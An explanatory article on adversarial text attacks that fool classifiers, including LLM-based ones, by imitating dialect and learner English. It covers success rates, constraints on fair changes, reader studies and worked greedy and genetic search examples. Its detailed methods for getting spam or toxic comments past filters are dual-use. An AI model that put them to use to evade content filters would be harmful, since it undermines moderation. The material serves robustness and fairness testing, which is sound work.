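# Adversarial text attacks that imitate dialect and learner English

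## What these attacks are and why non-standard English matters

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, for example as spam or not spam, or as a favourable or unfavourable film review. An adversarial text attack tries to make a classifier give the wrong label by changing how a text is written while keeping its meaning. Some of these attacks imitate English that people really write, using the grammar of a regional or social dialect or the errors of someone still learning the language.

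Here is one short film review in three versions:

- Standard English: "The actors are wonderful and the story never gets dull."
- Learner-like: "The actors is wonderful and story never get dull."
- Dialect-like: "The actors wonderful and the story don't never get dull."

The learner-like version has two agreement errors and a missing article. The dialect-like version follows African American English, in which speakers may leave out "are" and mark a negative more than once. A human reader takes all three versions as praise, so the correct label for each is "positive". If a classifier labels the dialect-like version "negative", perhaps because "don't" appeared mostly in complaints in its training data, the classifier is at fault.

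Changes even smaller than these can flip a label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, was further trained on reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes. It labelled this review negative, but changing "film" to "films" made the label positive.

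### The definition

Let x be the original text, y its true label, and f(x) the label that the target classifier (the model under test) gives it. A tester applies a perturbation, a change that turns x into a new text x′ with true label y′. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x) = y, y′ = y, and f(x′) ≠ y.

An attack succeeds when the classifier got the original text right, the change leaves the correct label the same, and the classifier gets the changed text wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) explain in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that the second condition is easy to assume in image research, where a tiny change in the pixels leaves a picture of a cat a picture of a cat. The assumption is less safe for text, because one word can reverse the meaning of a review. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a good share of supposedly harmless changes had altered the true label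 or left human raters disagreeing about it. Morris and colleagues therefore require an adversarial text to fool the model and also meet constraints on its meaning, its grammar, its overlap with the original and how suspicious it looks.

The true label also depends on the task. A missing article doesn't change whether a film review is positive or negative, but it does change the correct mark on a grammar test. A program that identifies a writer's dialect should give the three sentences above different labels.

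All of this also applies when the classifier is a large language model. The tester sends the model an instruction and the text, then maps its reply to a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks this kind of setup. Here, the function f stands for the whole setup, including the instruction.

### Access, queries and success rates

How an attacker finds x′ depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, including the gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. Some services return a score with each label, so the attacker can tell which changes are working as confidence in "positive" falls from 92% to 70% to 51%. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that most real services return only the label. The search is then harder because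 the attacker can't see any progress until the label flips.

A query is one submission of a text to the target classifier. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library for running such attacks, treats an attack as a search: the program generates allowed changes, queries the model with them and keeps the promising ones. If eight words in a sentence can each take four forms, the sentence has 4⁸ = 65,536 versions. A greedy search, which settles one word before it moves to the next, needs 24 queries (three alternatives for each of eight words), though it can miss combinations that only work together. A real attacker has reason to limit queries because they cost money and, as Guo and colleagues add, a stream of near-identical texts may expose the attacker.

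The usual measure of an attack is its success rate:

attack success rate = (texts first classified correctly that the attack turns into errors) ÷ (all texts first classified correctly)

The attack success rate is calculated only over texts that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) discard the other texts before perturbing anything, since the attack did not cause those errors. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 270 of those 900. The attack success rate is 30%. Accuracy falls to 630 out of 1,000, or 63%, which is the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate.

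A success rate means little, however, until one knows how the tester chose the changes. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, distinguish two procedures. In an average-case test the tester draws changes at random from a distribution that models real writing, and averages the results. In a worst-case test a search picks, for each text, the allowed version that does the classifier most harm. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, write the worst case as a formula. If A(x) is the set of allowed versions of x, then

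worst-case accuracy = the average, over all x, of the minimum, over x′ in A(x), of 1[f(x′) = y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A text scores 1 only if every allowed version of it gets the right label.

The two tests can give very different results for the same model. Yin and colleagues ran both on film reviews, using learner errors. Random errors, inserted in the proportions found in a collection of student essays, flipped 3.5% of the labels that RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, had got right. Their most effective search flipped 56% while changing a smaller share of the words (about 8%, compared with 14% for random errors), so the greater damage came from the choice of words rather than the number of errors.

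Tan and colleagues describe the worst-case result as a lower bound on performance. That is strictly true only if the search has tried every allowed version, which it seldom can. Pruthi and colleagues, who used a greedy search, more carefully call their score an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better search might have found more failures.

### Learner errors and dialect features

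A learner error is a departure from standard grammar or word choice typical of people writing in a second language. Yin and colleagues took theirs from NUCLE, a collection of essays by students at the National University of Singapore in which each faulty sentence is paired with a correction. One student wrote "Will the child blame the parents after he growing up?", and the correction changes "growing" to "grows". The student was presumably trying to write standard English, so the correction supplies what the student wanted.

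A dialect feature is a regular pattern in a variety of English and is correct within that variety. Speakers of African American English can leave out "are" in "the actors are wonderful", but not at the end of "I don't know where they are", where the dialect's grammar requires it. A sentence can therefore differ from standard English and still be grammatical in the dialect.

Linguists agreed that African American English has its own grammar long before anyone attacked a text classifier. In 1997, during a public row over the decision by schools in Oakland, California, to recognise the variety in teaching, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* described it as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "ungrammatical" and "broken English" as incorrect and demeaning. Discover's *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*,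 by a linguist who voted for the resolution, reports that public e-mails at the time called the variety "poor grammar".

Calling dialect features "errors" or "noise" also misleads testers. It makes a wrong label look like the fault of the input, so the obvious remedy seems to be cleaning up the input. Tan and colleagues object to "noisy" for much the same reason. They also prefer "reliability" to "robustness", because a standard engineering definition ties robustness to invalid inputs.

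Learner errors and dialect features can look the same in writing. "The story don't get dull" could come from a learner or from a fluent speaker of any of several dialects, and the classifier receives only the text. The distinction matters more in building the test, because testers draw learner errors from corpora of corrected writing and dialect features from descriptions of a dialect's grammar.

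### Where two lines of research meet

The first concern is security. Pruthi and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers are rare outside research, whereas spammers have long misspelled words to get past e-mail filters while keeping the message legible. In their experiments, changing one well-chosen character per sentence cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, a 2021 survey by Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, extends the concern to social media, where people may alter posts to get hate speech or misinformation past filters.

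The second line starts from people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, observe that developers train language systems as if everyone wrote fluent standard English, often the American kind, although about two thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language. Many native speakers use a dialect. A system that handles their writing badly may fail to understand them or may misread them, and the authors mention a man whom police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his post. (He had written "good morning" in Arabic, so the case shows what a misreading can cost and is no evidence about English dialects.)

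That paper combined the two lines of research. It applied the security researchers' method, searching for the change that hurts a model most, to the fairness researchers' question, using a program called Morpheus that alters word endings. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) still uses this approach, testing translation models with Morpheus and with errors typical of non-native writers.

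### The hostile writer and the ordinary writer

Because of this double origin, a tester has to decide whose behaviour a test represents. A hostile writer wants a particular text to get through, such as an advertisement for a fake product past a spam filter, and will try different versions until one does. The worst-case test models this writer if the tester limits the search to what such a person could manage. Pruthi and colleagues note that a real attacker may get only a few queries, and a search that uses thousands will overstate the danger.

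A classifier can mislabel a film review written in non-standard English even when the writer is not trying to fool it. The average-case test estimates how often this happens. At a rate of 3.5%, a site with a million reviews that would otherwise be labelled correctly would mislabel 35,000 of them. That figure is probably too high for learners like the Singapore students, because the random test of Yin and colleagues changed about 14% of the words, while only about 6% of the words in the students' essays contain errors.

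But an average doesn't show which users the errors affect. If a classifier mishandles one pattern, and a writer's dialect or first language produces that pattern in every other sentence, she will encounter the failure repeatedly while most users never see it. This is a reason to run worst-case searches on behalf of ordinary writers too. Tan and colleagues argue that people cannot work out by hand which inputs will break a large model, and that a search can find them if it keeps to one kind of real variation at a time.

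A fix designed to stop attackers may not help people who actually write in dialect or learner English, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues cite research on images in which models made robust to artificial changes gained little or no robustness to natural ones. In 2021, they considered this question underexplored for text.

### Why a filter cannot simply reject the text

People who run a filter have some defense against most other perturbations. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists many kinds, including look-alike characters ("à" for "a"), invisible characters, typos and synonyms. Hardly anyone puts an invisible character in the middle of an English word by accident, so a filter can remove it or refuse the text. Typos are common in honest writing, but they usually produce non-words, and software can guess the intended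 word. Pruthi and colleagues placed a word-recognition model in front of BERT and brought its accuracy under attack back up from 45.8% to 75%. Synonym swaps often read oddly. One attack that Morris and colleagues examined turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", and a grammar checker found kinds of errors in the altered texts that people almost never make.

"The story never get dull" contains no misspelling, and plenty of people would write it. A grammar checker may well detect the error, but the operator of a filter gains little from knowing it is there. In the Singapore essays, where the average sentence has 20 words, an error rate of 6% is roughly one error per sentence. A filter that refused every sentence with an error would refuse a large part of what those students write, and one that refused dialect features would turn away people who had made no error. *On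 The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) nonetheless repeats the usual view that grammar errors spoil an attack because a grammar checker can easily detect them. Guo and colleagues also count added grammar errors as a defect in an adversarial text.

This argument applies to each change on its own, but a search combines several. In the Morpheus paper, Tan and colleagues concede that their program chooses changes based on the target model's weaknesses, not the habits of real second-language speakers, and that some of its output is unrealistic. The program turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A reader might find any one of those three changes believable and still doubt that one person would make all of them in eight words.

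## Deciding which changes count as fair

An attack can use any change the tester's rules permit, so its success rate depends heavily on those rules. TextFooler, a 2019 attack, replaces words with near-synonyms. When Morris and colleagues tightened its rules but kept its search method, its success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 13.9% on IMDb film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp business reviews.

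The rules for fair changes define A(x), the set of allowed versions in the formula for worst-case accuracy. Adding versions to that set can lower the accuracy but never raise it, so two success rates are comparable only if both attacks followed the same rules. The TextFooler paper reported better results than those of GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack, but TextFooler also allowed looser substitutions. When Morris and colleagues applied TextFooler's rules to both searches, GeneticAttack's search had a success rate of 95.0%, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's, but needed about 40 times as many queries.

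### The four constraints

Morris and colleagues sort the rules that researchers had used into four constraints. They illustrate each one by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What the altered text must do | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Keep the meaning of the original | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | Add no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
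| Overlap | Share most of its characters with the original | "Sha1l i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Look as if nobody had modified it | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The "gonna" version keeps the meaning and is passable informal English, but a reader who knows the poem will suspect that someone has tampered with it.

Few attackers need to meet all four constraints. A student who wants a copied essay to pass a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who shares pirated PDFs doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because downloaders know the files are altered and don't mind. Morris and colleagues also exempt misspelling attacks from the grammaticality constraint, so there was a precedent by 2020 for dropping it when it doesn't suit the attack.

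### Why plausibility has to replace grammaticality

To measure grammaticality, Morris and colleagues ran original and altered texts through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 38% of the texts (50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack). Across 3,115 examples, errors like "to knew" rose from 2 to 123, and errors like "they does" rose from 7 to 78.

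The claim that people almost never make errors like "they does" is based on how rare such errors are in the original reviews, whose writers presumably used mostly fluent English. "They does" is an ordinary agreement error for a learner, and it is correct in some regional dialects.

Bad grammar is a by-product of synonym attacks, and forbidding it barely reduces their success. When Morris and colleagues removed the grammar check from their tightened version of TextFooler, its success rate on IMDb rose only from 13.9% to 15.0%. The attacks studied here, however, test how classifiers handle non-standard grammar. A strict grammar check would reject "The actors is wonderful" and every other learner error it recognised. If it recognised them all, A(x) would contain only the original text, and the classifier would appear perfectly robust.

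Ordinary writing doesn't meet a strict rule either. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran the same checker on unaltered IMDb reviews. It flagged an average of 10.8 errors per review, even with capitalisation ignored.

It is better to ask readers whether they believe a person could have written the text, which is its plausibility. Plausibility is close to non-suspicion, and Morris and colleagues note that non-suspicion depends on context, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. For learner and dialect English, the context has to include the writer. "The story never get dull" is plausible from a student learning English and much less so from a newspaper critic. Readers can't give a useful answer unless they know which writer to imagine.

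Plausibility concerns only who wrote the text. A reader may be certain that a human wrote a phishing email and still delete it because of its errors. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, note that cybersecurity courses teach people to do this.

Some researchers doubt that an attack needs to look natural. Tonni and colleagues cite a 2022 argument that someone slipping an insult past a filter only needs the insult to be understood. This objection is fair if the test represents a hostile writer whose readers will tolerate strange text. It doesn't apply when the test represents ordinary writers, because a classifier's response to a sentence no learner would produce doesn't show how it treats learners.

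### How testers enforce the rules

Most attacks apply automatic checks to each candidate text during the search and discard those that fail.

A part-of-speech check allows a word to be replaced only by another of the same class, such as a verb by a verb. It should stop "artificial suspense" from becoming "synthetic awaited", but TextFooler made that change in one of the examples Tonni and colleagues collected. How strict the check is depends on how finely the software divides the classes. If "get" and "gets" both count as verbs, the swap is allowed, but a finer scheme puts them in different classes and forbids it, which would rule out most attacks that change word endings.

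A similarity threshold works on whole sentences. A program called a sentence encoder turns the original and the altered sentence into two lists of numbers, u and v, and the attack computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The attack discards any candidate that scores below a chosen value. Many attacks also compare single words this way. TextFooler accepted word similarities as low as 0.5. Morris and colleagues raised that minimum to 0.9 and set the minimum for sentences at 0.98.

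Morris and colleagues chose their thresholds by asking readers to compare both versions of a text and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They propose an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. With the stricter thresholds, TextFooler's averages rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset. These thresholds suit synonym swaps, so a tester who drops articles or changes verb endings will have to set new ones.

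A cap limits how much of the text may change. Some attacks limit the number of characters changed, while others allow changes to at most 10% of the words. Caps help keep the text plausible. Mozes and colleagues found that readers rated texts as less natural as the share of replaced words rose, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). For short texts, a tester using a percentage cap also needs to say whether one change is always allowed, because 10% of an eight-word sentence is less than one word.

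Human review catches what these checks miss, but it is slow, so testers usually review a sample after the attack has finished.

### Small changes that alter the meaning

Learner errors and dialect features often involve tense, number, articles and negation. Most such changes leave the meaning alone, but each kind can also alter it:

| Change | Original | Altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | "I like this director's films." | "I liked this director's films." | Suggests that the writer no longer does |
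| Number | "The film had its moments." | "The film had its moment." | Some good scenes become a brief period of popularity |
| Article | "There are a few good jokes." | "There are few good jokes." | Mild praise becomes a complaint |
| Negation | "I could not fault the acting." | "I could fault the acting." | Praise becomes criticism |

A grammar checker should not flag any of the four altered sentences, because all are correct standard English. Each differs from its original by one word and at most four characters, so a limit on changed characters will rarely exclude it, and neither will a limit on changed words in a full-length review. A coarse part-of-speech check accepts "liked" for "like" and "moment" for "moments". When the change deletes a word, the check has no replacement word to compare with the original.

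Similarity scores are less predictable. Two sentences that share nearly all their words will often score high, so a loose threshold may let these pairs through. A strict threshold might catch some but would probably also reject many harmless errors. Many synonym attacks also use word representations that place opposites far apart, which helps prevent them from replacing "good" with "bad". That check compares a word with its replacement, so it can't detect a missing "not".

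Synonym attacks avoid much of this trouble because they leave small grammatical words alone. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 attack recipes, all of which forbid replacing "stopwords", the very common words that usually include "a", "the", "is" and "not". A test of learner or dialect English has to change those words, so it lacks that protection.

Multiple negation can make the correct label depend on whose English the text represents. Suppose a tester changes "Nobody liked it" to "Nobody didn't like it". In African American English, the new sentence can still mean that nobody liked it, but a reader who knows only standard English will probably conclude that everybody did. Only reviewers who know the dialect can confirm the correct label.

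### What readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran the largest survey of readers for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They asked 378 people about more than 3,000 texts from three datasets, some original and some altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Each person first judged five original and five altered texts one at a time, never seeing two versions of the same text. Readers thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. Later, the researchers told readers how many words a program had changed and asked them to find those words. Readers found about half (52% in the paper's summary, 45% as Tonni and colleagues report it).

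The 21% is as useful to a tester as the 60%. Readers who know that some texts are altered will also suspect some genuine ones, so the suspicion rate for altered texts means little unless it is compared with the rate for genuine texts.

Tonni and colleagues suspected that a yes-or-no question hid differences in how sure readers were. They altered 603 short film reviews with each of four attacks, which gave 3,015 texts including the originals. Paid readers scored each text from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer had altered it).

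| Texts | Average suspicion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 |
| GeneticAttack (synonyms) | 2.23 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.24 |
| Misspellings | 2.55 |
| BAE (words suggested by BERT) | 2.68 |

Only the misspelling attack and BAE differed from the originals by a statistically significant margin, although the other two attacks came close. If scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals.

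The gap between altered and original texts is 10 percentage points, compared with 39 in the earlier survey. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the results agree better if every score above 1 counts as suspicion. That raises the figure for altered texts to 71%, but it also raises the figure for originals to 61%, so the gap is still 10 points. The two surveys used different texts, attacks and questions, and nobody has established which difference matters. TextFooler also looked more suspicious than BAE in the first survey but less suspicious in the second.

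Readers found the misspelled texts more suspicious than those with synonym swaps, even though people often make typing mistakes. One likely reason is that the attack could alter up to half the words in a review. A search that adds many learner errors to a text may make readers suspicious for the same reason.

The readers also often disagreed. Tonni and colleagues collected three scores each for 315 of the texts, and all three matched for only 43 of them. Three readers can't settle whether a single text is plausible, though averages over hundreds of texts are more dependable. Those averages still depend on what readers expect. When Tonni and colleagues told readers in a follow-up that most of the texts were altered, the overall average rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

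Tonni and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.14 to 0.02) between readers' suspicion scores and 11 standard measures of similarity between the altered text and the original. For a tester, this is the most important result, because an attack can satisfy a similarity threshold and still produce text that readers find suspicious. A model they trained on the readers' scores did better, with a correlation of about 0.5. When they added it to TextFooler as an extra check, readers judged the checked version more human in 18 of 23 pairs of texts.

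### Odd word forms

None of this work isolates grammatical changes, but *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), by the same three researchers, came closer. They showed readers 1,800 customer reviews beside versions altered by TextFooler, with the changed words in colour, and asked them to rate how close the two versions were from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). They then looked at three kinds of change they expected readers to find odd.

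Altered names made a difference. Texts containing them, such as a review in which "the us and china" had become "the us and porcelain", averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 for all the texts. Inconsistent inflections appeared in 598 of the 1,800 pairs, and the texts containing them averaged 2.84. In a statistical model that separated the three kinds of change, inflections added about 0.01 points, well within chance. Foreign words had no significant effect either, but they appeared in only 22 texts.

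The study can't support the conclusion that readers tolerate wrong word forms. Its "inconsistent inflections" include swaps such as "technician" for "technical", which replace a word with one of a different class, whereas a learner who writes "he walk" has used the wrong form of the right verb. Every text in the comparison also contained TextFooler's other changes, so readers had to notice a wrong ending among several wrong words. Ratings of sentences altered by Morpheus, a program that changes only word endings, are more direct evidence.

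Tonni and colleagues then forbade all three kinds of change and reran the attack on the 449 texts that readers had scored 4 or 5. New ratings were better for 247 of them. Some of that improvement would probably have appeared anyway, because when raters disagree this much, the worst-scored texts tend to get better ratings the second time even if unchanged. The researchers didn't rerate the old versions as a control.

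### Attacks written by people

If readers find machine-made changes odd, a tester might ask people to write the changes instead. Mozes and colleagues tried this with 43 paid volunteers and 170 film reviews. The participants tried to fool a classifier, a version of RoBERTa, by replacing single words, but they could not add or delete any. After each change they saw how confident the classifier was in its label. They fooled it with 86% of the reviews in a practice round without rules, and with 48.8% when they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar.

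Other people then rated the results. Among the reviews that had fooled the classifier, only 58% of the human-written ones still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 82% to 86% for three other programs. The raters did not find the human-written reviews significantly more natural than the machine-made ones. LanguageTool found new errors in about a third of the human-written reviews, although the participants had instructions to avoid errors. But people needed far fewer queries, about 11 per successful text compared with 515 for TextFooler.

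The likely explanation for the 58% is that participants were watching the classifier's confidence. The easiest way to make a negative review look positive to a classifier is to make the review itself more positive, and a person trying to win may not notice when they have gone too far. Someone other than the person who made the changes should therefore judge them.

TextFooler's 93% also needs careful interpretation, because keeping the label is easier than keeping the meaning. In one IMDb review it changed "the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "the neatest movies", and readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. When Morris and colleagues asked directly about meaning, TextFooler averaged only 3.41 out of 5 on IMDb reviews. A tester should ask about both the label and the meaning, particularly for long texts.

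### Filtering at scale

People cannot review every text by hand when an attack produces hundreds of thousands, so Zhu and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division built an automatic filter. They ran the 25 attack recipes against three classifiers that detect toxic comments and collected 936,742 altered comments that the classifiers wrongly labelled harmless. The filter kept 264,672 of them, which make up the TaeBench dataset.

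To pass the filter, an altered comment must still be toxic, have few grammatical problems, and read as if a person had written it. Changing "imbecile" to "knucklehead" passes, but changing "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" fails because the insult is gone and the classifier correctly let the comment through. After each step, human annotators checked a random sample of 200 comments.

| Step | Comments left | Toxic, according to annotators | Natural, according to annotators |
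|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove poor grammar (LanguageTool) | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text (a trained classifier) | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove comments no longer toxic (two models must agree) | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

More than two thirds of the discarded comments were exact duplicates, so the 72% figure overstates how many adversarial examples are bad. Of the distinct comments, the filter kept 56%. Most of the other losses came in the last step, which removed about 137,000 comments. Annotators had found only about 12% of the comments entering that step to be non-toxic, so the filter must have removed many valid examples along with the bad ones.

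The grammar step removed about 50,000 comments, but the share that annotators called natural didn't rise. Samples of 200 could miss a true change of several points, so the step may still have helped. However, the result provides no evidence that a grammar checker selects the texts that people find believable.

The annotators' instructions allow more than the filter does. They define natural text as text that a person could plausibly write, even if it falls outside "school grammar". One of their examples of natural text contains both "ain't" and "u say u is", but the grammar step is meant to remove subject-verb disagreement. Someone testing with learner or dialect English can borrow the definition and leave out the grammar step. The naturalness classifier would need retraining on real learner or dialect writing, because it began as a model for judging whether English sentences are acceptable.

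### A specification to write before starting

A tester who sets the thresholds after seeing the results can get almost any success rate, so the rules should be written down before the first query. The example below is for a film-review classifier and represents learners like the Singapore students.

The plausibility check should compare altered reviews with unaltered reviews by real learners. If readers instead compare altered reviews with originals in standard English, any distrust of learner English will count against the attack.

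| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Label film reviews as positive or negative |
| Writer represented | University students with English as a second language, not trying to deceive anyone |
| Allowed changes | Articles, noun number and subject–verb agreement, using only errors found in corrected student essays |
| Forbidden changes | Adding or removing a negative word; removing "a" before "few" or "little"; changing the tense of a verb that gives an opinion; changing a name |
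| Amount | One change for every 20 words, and always at least one |
| Grammar checker | Record new errors but reject nothing because of them |
| Similarity threshold | Set it on 100 pairs that readers have already judged, including pairs like "a few" and "few" |
| Search | At most 100 queries per review, with the same rules for every attack under comparison |
| Sample for review | 200 altered reviews that fooled the classifier, chosen at random, with three readers for each question |
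| Meaning | Readers see both versions and say whether the changes preserve the meaning; the average must be at least 4 out of 5 |
| Label | Different readers see only the altered review and label it; the majority must choose the original label |
| Plausibility | A third group, told who the writers are, sees altered reviews mixed with genuine learner reviews; the share they doubt may be at most 10 points higher for the altered ones |

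The pass mark for meaning comes from Morris and colleagues, and the limit on changes roughly matches the error rate in the Singapore essays. The other numbers are starting points. With 200 reviews, a pass rate of 80% is uncertain by about 5 or 6 percentage points either way, so a tester who needs more precision needs a larger sample.

For a dialect test, the tester would take the list of allowed changes from a description of the dialect's grammar. Speakers of the dialect would do all three reviews, partly because a rule applied in the wrong place produces sentences that no speaker would say. To simulate a hostile writer, the tester might relax the plausibility limit and set the query limit to match the number of queries the real service would allow. Every version of the test keeps the checks on meaning and label. An altered text that fails either check is not an adversarial example, and the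 tester must correct the success rate accordingly.

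## Inserting errors drawn from learners' essays

A test limited to errors that learners make requires a record of those errors and a way to insert them into other texts. Yin and colleagues drew the errors for their 2020 experiments from NUCLE, a corpus of corrected student essays from Singapore. The experiments cover every stage, from counting corrections to scoring four models. They also show how easily errors that few learners would make can get into such a test.

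### From corrections to confusion sets

*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English* (Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu, 2013) introduced NUCLE, a fully annotated corpus that contains about 59,800 sentences. Each marked error carries one of 27 tags, such as one for prepositions and one for verb forms. Developers of grammar-correction programs also use NUCLE, and the organisers of a 2013 contest gave it to every team as training data (*The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*). The organisers note that a correction program has to cope with several errors that interact. A program that inserts errors one at a time will not reproduce those interactions.

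Yin and colleagues chose eight frequent types of single-word error. For each type, they built confusion sets, which are groups of words or forms that writers use in place of one another.

| Error type | What can replace what | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Article | "a", "an", "the" or nothing | "the ending" → "ending" |
| Preposition | 29 words such as "in", "on" and "at", or nothing | "set in Rome" → "set at Rome" |
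| Linking word | 17 words such as "but", "so" and "although", or nothing | "although it drags" → "but it drags" |
| Noun number | Singular and plural | "two hours" → "two hour" |
| Subject–verb agreement | The two present-tense forms | "it works" → "it work" |
| Verb form | Present, past, progressive and perfect | "he plays" → "he playing" |
| Word choice | Ten synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning | "a funny film" → "a comical film" |
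| Word order | An adverb and a neighbouring adjective, participle or modal verb | "will never return" → "never will return" |

Some confusions are much more common than others, so a program that imitates learners needs a weight for each one. The weight w(i, j) is the probability that the program replaces the correct word i with the wrong word j. It comes from c(i, j), the number of times students wrote j where the correction has i. The simplest calculation divides each count by the total for the correct word:

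w(i, j) = c(i, j) ÷ (the sum of c(i, k) over every wrong choice k)

Suppose the corrections supply "in" 200 times, in places where students had written "on" 90 times, "at" 60 times, "to" 10 times and nothing 40 times. The weights for "in" are then 0.45 for "on", 0.30 for "at", 0.05 for "to" and 0.20 for leaving the word out. These weights don't measure how often students get "in" wrong, because the counts exclude the places where they got it right.

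Yin and colleagues used counts like these only for articles, prepositions and linking words. Noun number and agreement need no weights because each word has only one alternative. For verb forms and word choice, the program treated every alternative as equally likely, regardless of which ones students tend to write.

The choice of corpus also affects the result. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) compares the corrections in three learner corpora. Spelling accounts for 0.26% of corrections in NUCLE but 9.59% in FCE. A test that copies its errors from NUCLE will contain almost no misspellings, although many learners misspell words.

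### Errors drawn at random

For the average-case test, a parser, which works out a sentence's grammatical structure, first finds the places where each type of error could occur. The program then draws an error type in proportion to its frequency in NUCLE, picks one of the suitable places at random, and draws the wrong word according to the weights.

Yin and colleagues allowed changes to at most 15% of the words in a sentence, and the random procedure came close to that limit. That rate is well above the error rate in NUCLE, but Marcuzzi and colleagues give 10% to 20% as the typical range for learner corpora, so it may be realistic for other groups of learners.

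### Three searches for the worst errors

The worst-case searches ignore the weights. For each word, the search may use any replacement that the confusion sets allow, so it can replace "behind" with "until" no matter how rarely students confuse the two.

All three searches need the classifier's probability for the correct label. The greedy search first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the probability falls. Then it goes down the ranking, tries every allowed change to each word, and keeps the one that lowers the probability most. It stops when the predicted label flips or when it reaches the limit on changes.

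The review "The story moves quickly and the actors bring real warmth to a simple plot" has 14 words, so a limit of 15% allows two changes. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each word has only three possible replacements. The classifier initially assigns "positive" a probability of 0.94. Deleting "warmth" lowers it to 0.71, and deleting "moves" lowers it to 0.80. Every other deletion lowers it less, so the search starts with "warmth".

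| Change tried | Text so far | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warmth" → "warmths" | Original | 0.85 | Rejected |
| "warmth" → "passion" | Original | 0.79 | Rejected |
| "warmth" → "heat" | Original | 0.66 | Kept |
| "moves" → "moved" | With "heat" | 0.61 | Label unchanged |
| "moves" → "move" | With "heat" | 0.58 | Label unchanged |
| "moves" → "moving" | With "heat" | 0.43 | Label flips |

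The result is "The story moving quickly and the actors bring real heat to a simple plot." Finding it took 21 queries: one for the original, 14 for the deletions and six for the changes.

The greedy search does not go back and change "heat", even if "warmths" and "move" together would have done more damage. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partly altered versions. Yin and colleagues kept the best five, so in the example beam search would keep all three replacements for "warmth" and try each form of "moves" with each.

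The genetic algorithm makes 60 copies of the sentence, each with one random change, and submits them to the classifier. The most damaging copy goes into the next generation unchanged. To fill the other 59 places, the program repeatedly picks two copies, favouring the more damaging ones, combines their changes and adds another at random. It stops when a copy changes the classifier's label or when the number of generations reaches 23% of the number of words. A 22-word sentence gets up to five generations, or about 300 queries.

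### Success rates

Yin and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa and two older systems, InferSent (2017) and ELMo (2018). They tested them on film reviews and on three tasks that use pairs of sentences. In MRPC the model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing, in MNLI whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and in QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The attacks altered only one sentence in each pair.

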